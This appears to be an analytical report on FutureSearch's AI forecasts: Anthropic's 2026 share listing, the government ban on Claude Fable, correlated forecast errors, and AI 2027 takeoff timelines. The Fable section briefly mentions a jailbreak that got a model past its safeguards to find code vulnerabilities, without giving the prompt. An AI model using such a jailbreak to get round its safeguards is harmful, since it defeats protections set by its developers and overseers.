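| 20 August | 26 October 2026 | $1.82 trillion | $140 billion |
| 16 October | 24 November 2026 | $1.80 trillion | $112 billion |
| 26 October | 24 November 2026 | $1.81 trillion | $115 billion |
| Outcome | 18 November 2026 | $1.28 trillion | Not yet known |

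The last median forecast was only six days later than the actual date. FutureSearch looked at 22 large US share sales since 2019, which took a median of 27.5 days from public filing to pricing. This suggested a date of 22 November. FutureSearch then allowed for much later dates in case of delays, including from a dispute with the Pentagon, so the actual date fell at the 10th percentile of its forecast.

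On 26 October, Polymarket did better, giving about an 88% chance of a listing by the end of November, while FutureSearch gave 57%. Polymarket's Brier score was 0.01 and FutureSearch's was 0.18. In June, FutureSearch had also been less sure than the market that Anthropic would list before OpenAI, giving it a 63% chance against 83%. FutureSearch accepted that the market had been closer on both questions.

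FutureSearch's forecast of the company's value was further off. Its median was 41% above the actual value at the first-day close, $1.28 trillion, which was just above the forecast's 10th percentile of $1.26 trillion. Part of the reason may be how FutureSearch counted shares. The forecast resolved on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, at the closing price of $97.17. The fully diluted value, which also counts shares the company may have to issue later, was about $1.76 trillion, close to FutureSearch's median. The investor estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that FutureSearch had cited were also fully diluted.

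Five days before the listing, FutureSearch began using shares outstanding to forecast Anthropic's value after 90 days, and cut that forecast from $1.65 trillion to $1.16 trillion. It left its median forecast for the first day at $1.81 trillion. The two forecasts implied that Anthropic would lose more than a third of its value within three months, but the gap probably reflects the different share counts more than an expected fall.

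FutureSearch's forecasts of Anthropic's valuation did not reliably become more accurate as more news came in. The June median of $1.10 trillion was closer to the outcome than any later median. In April, *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) put the 90th percentile at $1.04 trillion, and the outcome was higher. At the time, FutureSearch warned that it might be relying too much on how fast companies grew in the past. By late August it had reacted to a $65 billion run rate and reports of a valuation above $2 trillion, and its forecast was too high.

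The revenue forecast won't resolve until May 2027. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is about $67 billion a year, so revenue must nearly double to reach the latest median of $128 billion, which has an 80% range of $92 billion to $188 billion. The median has risen, fallen and risen again since June, which suggests that FutureSearch is quite unsure how quickly Anthropic's growth will slow.

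### When would Claude Fable return?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable and the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The official reason was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Someone had asked Fable to read a program's code and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

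Schwarz wanted to know when Fable would come back, partly because FutureSearch used it. In *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026), he argued that this depended on why the government had acted, which was unclear. He therefore made conditional forecasts, each giving the probability of an outcome on the assumption that one explanation was true. The model had 33 main forecasts and took him twelve to sixteen hours. This is the version of 23 June:

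| Explanation | Weight | Median return for US users | Chance Fable returns weakened | Chance of a negotiated compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | 10% | 3 July | 14% | 45% |
| Fable is dangerous in anyone's hands | 8% | 18 September | 58% | 49% |
| Danger of foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 21% | 54% |
| Political leverage | 52% | 9 July | 22% | 49% |

The order barred foreigners but let the US government keep its access. Schwarz thought this made more sense as a response to worries about foreign rivals than to a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands. He gave politics the most weight because the government had singled out Anthropic, even though competing models would respond to the same prompt in much the same way. The company was already fighting the administration in court and had just filed to sell shares.

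The overall probability of an outcome is the sum of the conditional probabilities, each multiplied by its weight. For a weakened return this gives

(0.10 × 14%) + (0.08 × 58%) + (0.30 × 21%) + (0.52 × 22%) = 23.8%, or about 24%.

Although the figure for the second explanation is 58%, it adds less than five percentage points because Schwarz thought that explanation so unlikely. The same calculation for a compromise gives 50.1%, which matches his published overall figure of 50%.

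Combining the scenarios' dates in the same way gave a median of about 10 July. A direct forecast made without the scenarios gave 2 July. Schwarz trusted the scenarios more and settled on 9 July, with a 29% chance of a return by 1 July.

Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The median date was eight days too late, while the simpler forecast was off by one day. On Polymarket, the probability of a return by 1 July was briefly 73% on 18 June, but by 25 June it had fallen to about 30%, almost the same as Schwarz's figure.

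FutureSearch says it also did well in predicting a compromise and continued restrictions on Mythos, but both claims are debatable. Anthropic did add a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but Schwarz had described the compromise as a return for Americans, with foreign access still limited. The outcome also resembles another of his scenarios, which he gave a 27% chance, where the government backs off in exchange for very little. On Mythos, FutureSearch's Fable article describes a return only for about 100 vetted US organisations, while its Anthropic revenue forecast has Mythos returning worldwide on 1 July.

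Schwarz was clearly wrong about when foreign access would return. He had given it about a 5% chance of returning by 1 July, and his median date for foreign customers was spring 2027.

### When forecasts share a mistake

Schwarz had been most confident in the conclusions that held whichever of the four explanations was true. One of these was that Americans would get Fable back first and foreign customers last. He had forecast each group's return independently of the others, and he took the agreement between the forecasts as a useful check.

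Forecasts can agree because they share a mistake. Errors are correlated when they tend to go in the same direction, often because the forecasts rely on the same source or assumption. Averaging reduces correlated errors less than independent ones. If n forecasts each have error variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For 33 independent forecasts, that is about 3% of σ², but with a correlation of 0.5, it stays above half of σ² however many forecasts one adds.

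Changing the weights on the explanations would not help either. If foreign access has a 5% chance under every explanation, its overall chance is 5% whatever the weights are.

The shared assumption was probably about how the ban would end. Schwarz expected Anthropic to readmit Americans by checking users' nationality, but foreigners to have to wait until the government made a real concession. Instead, the government lifted the whole order at once. In the interview shortly after Fable's return, transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Schwarz said he suspected a series of correlated errors but had not fully worked out where his reasoning went wrong. He may also have been unlucky, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

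FutureSearch's guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* says that a condition doesn't affect the outcome if the forecast is nearly the same with and without it. The Fable forecast suggests that the two versions could also match because they contain the same error.

### Reconciling forecasts automatically

For Fable, Schwarz looked for inconsistencies between forecasts and fixed them by hand. FutureSearch has since automated this kind of work in a step it calls world modeling. After the agents research a question, this step compares their forecast with earlier ones on related questions, forms a single view of the factors they share, and revises forecasts that don't fit that view.

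Some inconsistencies break the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues give the example of an AI that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. World modeling is also meant to find subtler problems. In *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, FutureSearch imagines an agent that gives an 8% chance to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance to Russia invading Austria. Both numbers could be right, but they imply that if Russia invades such a country, it has an 88% chance of invading Austria. A sensible fix would raise the first number slightly and lower the second a lot.

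FutureSearch tested the step on nine agents using Bench to the Future, its benchmark of already resolved questions. Their Brier scores improved by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the nine gains were statistically significant. The largest gain is only about 2% of a typical score. But most questions had no related ones to compare, and where the step changed a forecast, the average gain was 0.0048. According to *The shared world model behind every forecast*, running the step on the whole benchmark costs a few dollars, compared with a few thousand for the research.

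The agents that needed the least correction were usually the most accurate. The correction moved Claude Opus 5's forecasts by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and those of Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate agent, by 2.04. FutureSearch suggests using consistency as an early sign of which agents to trust on questions that will take decades to resolve. It acknowledges that forecasts can be consistent but wrong, but thinks this takes effort, because each forecast must be defensible and all of them must be wrong in the same direction. However, Schwarz's Fable forecasts were consistent but wrong by accident.

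World modeling should be good at catching obvious disagreements between forecasts. On 18 June, FutureSearch's main Fable forecast gave 12 July as the median date for the model's return for Americans. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast in 2026* (2026), published the same day, gave 22 July for the model's return. A step that compared the two forecasts would probably have flagged the difference.

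It probably would not have caught the mistake about foreign access. Schwarz gave Americans a 29% chance of regaining access to Fable by 1 July and foreigners a 5% chance, which implies that if Fable did return by then, foreigners would have it back about one time in six. Those forecasts are consistent if Anthropic has to readmit Americans separately, but comparing them with each other cannot show whether that assumption is true. The comparison could even make the forecasts less accurate. If one agent had given foreign access a 40% chance, the step might have lowered that forecast as an outlier.

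The same risk applies to the company forecasts, because FutureSearch reconciles its published AI forecasts with one another whenever it refreshes them. A person can still overrule the result, as in late August, when FutureSearch rejected the proposed changes to its forecasts of Anthropic's listing date and first-day value. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* documentation warns that world modeling pulls later runs of a question toward earlier ones, so users who want an independent second forecast would need to turn it off. Even then, the new forecast may share assumptions with the old one if it comes from the same models and sources.

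## What does Schwarz expect from AI progress, and what should be done about it?

FutureSearch's longest-range forecasts are about AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might soon overtake people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario as one in which coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

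According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, FutureSearch provided independent forecasts for the report's research on timelines, revenue and takeoff (the period between the first AI that can automate coding and superintelligence). In its press release, FutureSearch (2025) counted "five major forecasts" of its own in the report. Its forecasters did not write the scenario, and they expected events to move more slowly than it describes.

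### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The first big milestone in the scenario is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which FutureSearch co-authored, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. People might still have to decide which experiments to run.

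The forecasters' main method starts with RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks such as making code run faster. Skilled people typically score 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The forecasters took a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, as their starting point. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

An AI with that score would still be far from a superhuman coder, because the tasks are short and self-contained and come with automatic scoring. The forecasters therefore listed what it would lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. A simulation adds up the gaps, then shortens the total because AI will speed up research along the way. These are the median estimates:

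| Gap, in months at the 2024 pace | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
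| **Median year from this model** | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| **Median year, allowing for other factors** | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long tasks slightly sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did. But its medians for the stages after that add up to about 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. All three were very unsure. FutureSearch's 80% range for the final date ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

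FutureSearch later said it had predicted about three times as long a wait as the other forecasters. That is right for Jurkovic, whose median was about three years away when FutureSearch's was more than eight. But Lifland's median was about five years away, so FutureSearch's predicted wait was less than twice as long as Lifland's.

### The case for a slower path

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz explained FutureSearch's longer gaps. The biggest dispute was over feedback. AI systems learn to code partly from tests that immediately show whether a program works, but most real projects have no such tests. If a task takes a person six months, developers may need about that long to produce good training examples or to check the AI's results. Schwarz therefore found it hard to imagine developers building an AI for such tasks much faster than that.

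Lifland thought an AI that could finish long projects would already have handled many vague subtasks, so most of this gap would have closed by then. But he admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly brought less practical benefit than he expected.

FutureSearch also doubted that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was just a bigger version of a small change. Such a change might need new training methods, and the data for them would be hard to make. The other forecasters relied on an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. It also allowed about ten months more than the others for unforeseen problems, and thought communication between agents was the most likely one. Even on a narrow project, a team of agents must decide which approach to try first, who does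 what, and how to put the pieces together.

The forecasters disagreed about takeoff too. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long each further step would take if only humans did the research, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make progress in AI software five times faster, and that an AI matching the best researchers would make it 25 times faster. Their median for the time between those two systems was 0.3 years, and FutureSearch's was 0.55. For the next step, to an AI vastly better than any human researcher, their median was again 0.3 years, and FutureSearch's was one year.

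For that second step, FutureSearch estimated that human researchers working alone would need 11.5 years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 19. Its longer forecast therefore seems to reflect doubt about how much AI would speed up the work. Dividing the median human-only time by the median forecast gives an average speed-up of roughly 12-fold for FutureSearch and 60-fold for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

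FutureSearch's other argument was that if selling products is profitable enough, a company may never make the enormous investment in automated research that the scenario describes. The scenario requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own internal use, but in April 2025 OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue.

### Criticism of the timelines model

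Critics concentrated on the report's simpler method, which extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it can complete at a given success rate. The research group METR had found that this length was doubling every few months. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

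4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon then becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whether AI in March 2025 could do 15-minute tasks or only 15-second ones. So in this version of the model, the assumption about growth matters much more than the data on what AI can do today.

Lifland replied that the two can't be separated in this way, because someone who starts from a much shorter time horizon should also think accelerating growth less likely at that point. In May 2025 he changed the model so that the chance of acceleration rises as tasks get longer, and he accounted better for diminishing returns to research. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with this method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the benchmark method.

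FutureSearch made no forecast with the time-horizon method, so this criticism doesn't affect its dates, but a bug in the benchmark method probably does. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the model was supposed to use a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that the bug had made their median about nine months earlier. They also warned that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

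That month the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. This moved the project's forecasts closer to FutureSearch's.

Other readers objected to the title. One complaint in *Comments on AI 2027* was that the forecasters expected superhuman coders to arrive later than 2027, so the warning would look wrong just before people needed it. The reply was that each of the scenario's authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year and gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then. Both points are fair, because the most likely year can come well before the median when the range extends past 2050, but few people who see the title will think of that.

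### Six months later

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) checked the business argument against what the companies had done by October. OpenAI had moved strongly toward consumers, with a video app and shopping features, though it had also built a coding agent. Meta and xAI were promoting AI companions, and Google's priorities had hardly changed. Only Anthropic was focused on using coding agents to speed up its own research. Schwarz thought this made the scenario less likely, because Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down if its models became dangerous.

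The other forecasters had meanwhile pushed their dates back. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2029, and Lifland's was around 2032, though their statements weren't all about the same milestone. FutureSearch called both developments light evidence for its own view. It acknowledged that if takeoff came in 2029 or 2032, the others would still have been closer than FutureSearch.

The review also drew on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just argued that coding agents were a long way from working properly. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recounts that Karpathy reversed that opinion two months later, calling agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". AI Futures then moved its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. That milestone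 is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so the dates aren't directly comparable with FutureSearch's 2033.

These forecasters' earlier dates in April 2026 should count as light evidence against FutureSearch if their later dates in October 2025 counted as light evidence for it. The business argument has also weakened. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue within nine months of its release. Anthropic also uses it for its own research, so at least in this case commercial success has helped pay for the kind of AI the scenario depends on.

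### Schwarz's view in 2026

In the July 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Schwarz said he was "unhappy to report" that he thought the AI 2027 story was "generally correct". He wasn't sure about the exact timing but expected something like superintelligence around 2031, a forecast he said had stayed roughly stable since the work on AI 2027.

This is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's published median, which put even the superhuman coder in 2033, but Schwarz was probably always less cautious than his colleagues. In the October 2025 review he wrote that his timeline was shorter than the FutureSearch median. According to Apolo, a company blog, Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence in January 2026 was 2031, the same as Schwarz's date, and Lifland's was in the mid-2030s.

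Schwarz's main reason is that AI is making researchers inside the leading companies more productive. He says he publicly predicted that Anthropic would "run away with it" because its talented staff had the best feedback loop between using their own AI and improving it. Anthropic's revenue has since overtaken OpenAI's, which fits the prediction. But Schwarz points out that this is a single case, and a company can also win customers with a better product or sales team. The October review had identified the same feedback loop but did not forecast that Anthropic would come out ahead.

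The evidence that AI is speeding up research is mostly indirect. In April 2025 Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Kokotajlo's 2026 update relies on longer time horizons, the growth of coding agents and the opinions of AI company researchers. It also estimates that events have moved about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. This shows that AI has become much better at coding and that people will pay for it, but a lab's research may speed up much less than its coding, since researchers must still choose experiments and wait for results. Wiblin reviewed the recent signs of acceleration and found them less decisive than they first appear, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

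METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) supports a date close to Schwarz's, even with deliberately conservative assumptions. It doesn't predict how quickly superintelligence would follow. It also treats coding and research judgment as a single skill, so it can't show whether judgment will hold progress back once AI has automated coding.

Schwarz has also criticised the time-horizon data. When researchers extended the measurements to more fields in 2025, he replied that they had still left out white-collar work other than software. Self-driving seemed to him the only new field with much relevance to jobs, and he thought replacing drivers would change the world less than replacing lawyers, doctors and accountants. He wondered whether agents in those jobs could reliably do only tasks of 10 to 20 minutes, which would make a doubling time hard to measure.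 The April 2026 update still treats METR's coding trend as its best single piece of evidence. Relying on coding data is less of a problem for AI 2027, where AI automates coding and research first, than for forecasts of the wider economy.

### Can AI forecast a transformed world?

Schwarz's 2031 date raises a problem for his own product. FutureSearch's agents built their record on questions about elections, bills and companies that resolve within months. One of the best forecasters Schwarz has worked with expects to lose to FutureSearch on such questions, but to have a huge advantage once AI has transformed the world. The forecaster thinks that AI learns from past events, and that creative, lateral thinking will be an advantage in strange conditions.

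Schwarz replied that AI is improving so fast that it will master this kind of thinking too. He admitted that this is hard to test. As AI causes stranger events, forecasting sites will post questions about them, and the results will gradually provide evidence. He said that people aren't very good at imagining a transformed world either, so an AI wouldn't have to do much to beat them.

His last point is stronger than his first. Rapid improvement on ordinary questions doesn't show that the skill will carry over to unprecedented ones, and testing an AI on slightly strange events may not show much about how well it would forecast extremely strange ones. But anyone who dismisses the AI's forecast still has to rely on some other forecast, and human forecasters have no track record in a world that strange.

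Scott Alexander faced this choice when he asked about a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen's system gave it 2.2%. Alexander called this an "uh oh" moment because his movement had put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He also wrote some of Plan A, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime with China as central to the plan.

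He decided that the question was outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable, noting that AI experts had sometimes predicted AI's course better than superforecasters had. He conceded that it was "a bad look" to reject the AI forecasters the first time their forecasts seriously challenged his worldview.

Alexander's reason is only partly convincing. Whether two rival governments will sign a treaty with intrusive inspections is a fairly ordinary geopolitical question, and past arms control gives some guide. The AI experts he mentions may have an advantage on the more unusual question of how governments would behave if they became frightened of AI. The agreement between the two systems is little extra evidence, since both may be making the same mistake. Even if 1% is right, the treaty could be worth pursuing if it would prevent a large enough disaster. To decide, its supporters would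 need conditional forecasts of how much their efforts could raise the chance.

### Slowing AI and making better decisions

Schwarz places himself "very much in the AI-safety camp". He wants slower AI development, more funding for safety research and more policy work. He expects governments and companies to make decisions about AI this century that people will look back on the way they now look back on decisions about communism, the Second World War and the atom bomb. He doesn't think accurate forecasts inform those decisions now, but he believes that within a couple of years AI could give everyone advice as shrewd as Henry Kissinger's, from a system that is actually trying to help. He argues that slowing down would leave time for that advice to become available before governments and companies make the most important choices.

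Schwarz did not say how to slow AI down, and FutureSearch's forecaster gives a very low probability to the treaty Alexander asked about. Schwarz also expects the technology to arrive before people have learned to use the advice.

Schwarz's earlier prediction about prediction markets gives reason for doubt. Five or ten years ago, he was confident that large, visible markets on politics, technology and the economy would lead to wiser government. Polymarket and Kalshi now exist, but he doesn't see them leading to better decisions, and he calls his prediction "totally falsified". He suggests this may be because the markets have been prominent for only about a year and habits change slowly. It may also be because most users are trading and gambling, so they never learn the humility that comes from writing down forecasts and studying the mistakes.

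Both explanations leave room for AI forecasts to do better, but people may still not think to use them. When Schwarz showed FutureSearch's first forecaster to dozens of managers and other smart people in late 2023, he was shocked that they couldn't think what to ask it, although they spent all day making decisions that depended on predictions. Alexander is also pessimistic. He sees well-informed people repeat false claims online that they could correct by quickly asking a chatbot, though he thinks a long record of AI being right might slowly build trust.

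AI companies may use forecasts more than governments do. Schwarz imagines that during Anthropic's dispute with the US government over Claude Fable, the company's leaders asked how likely officials were to relent if it sent a letter or weakened the model, though he has no evidence that they did. He expects that by 2029 forecasting could improve the companies' decisions much as coding agents already speed up their engineering.

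That prospect is in tension with his wish to slow AI down. Schwarz also recommends forecasting to the companies as a test for their models, because it offers an endless supply of very hard questions whose answers become known with time. Developers could also train models on those questions, and better forecasting might then make the models more capable in general. Schwarz argues for building these systems anyway, because he thinks AI progress will otherwise "get away from all of us" before better forecasts can help.
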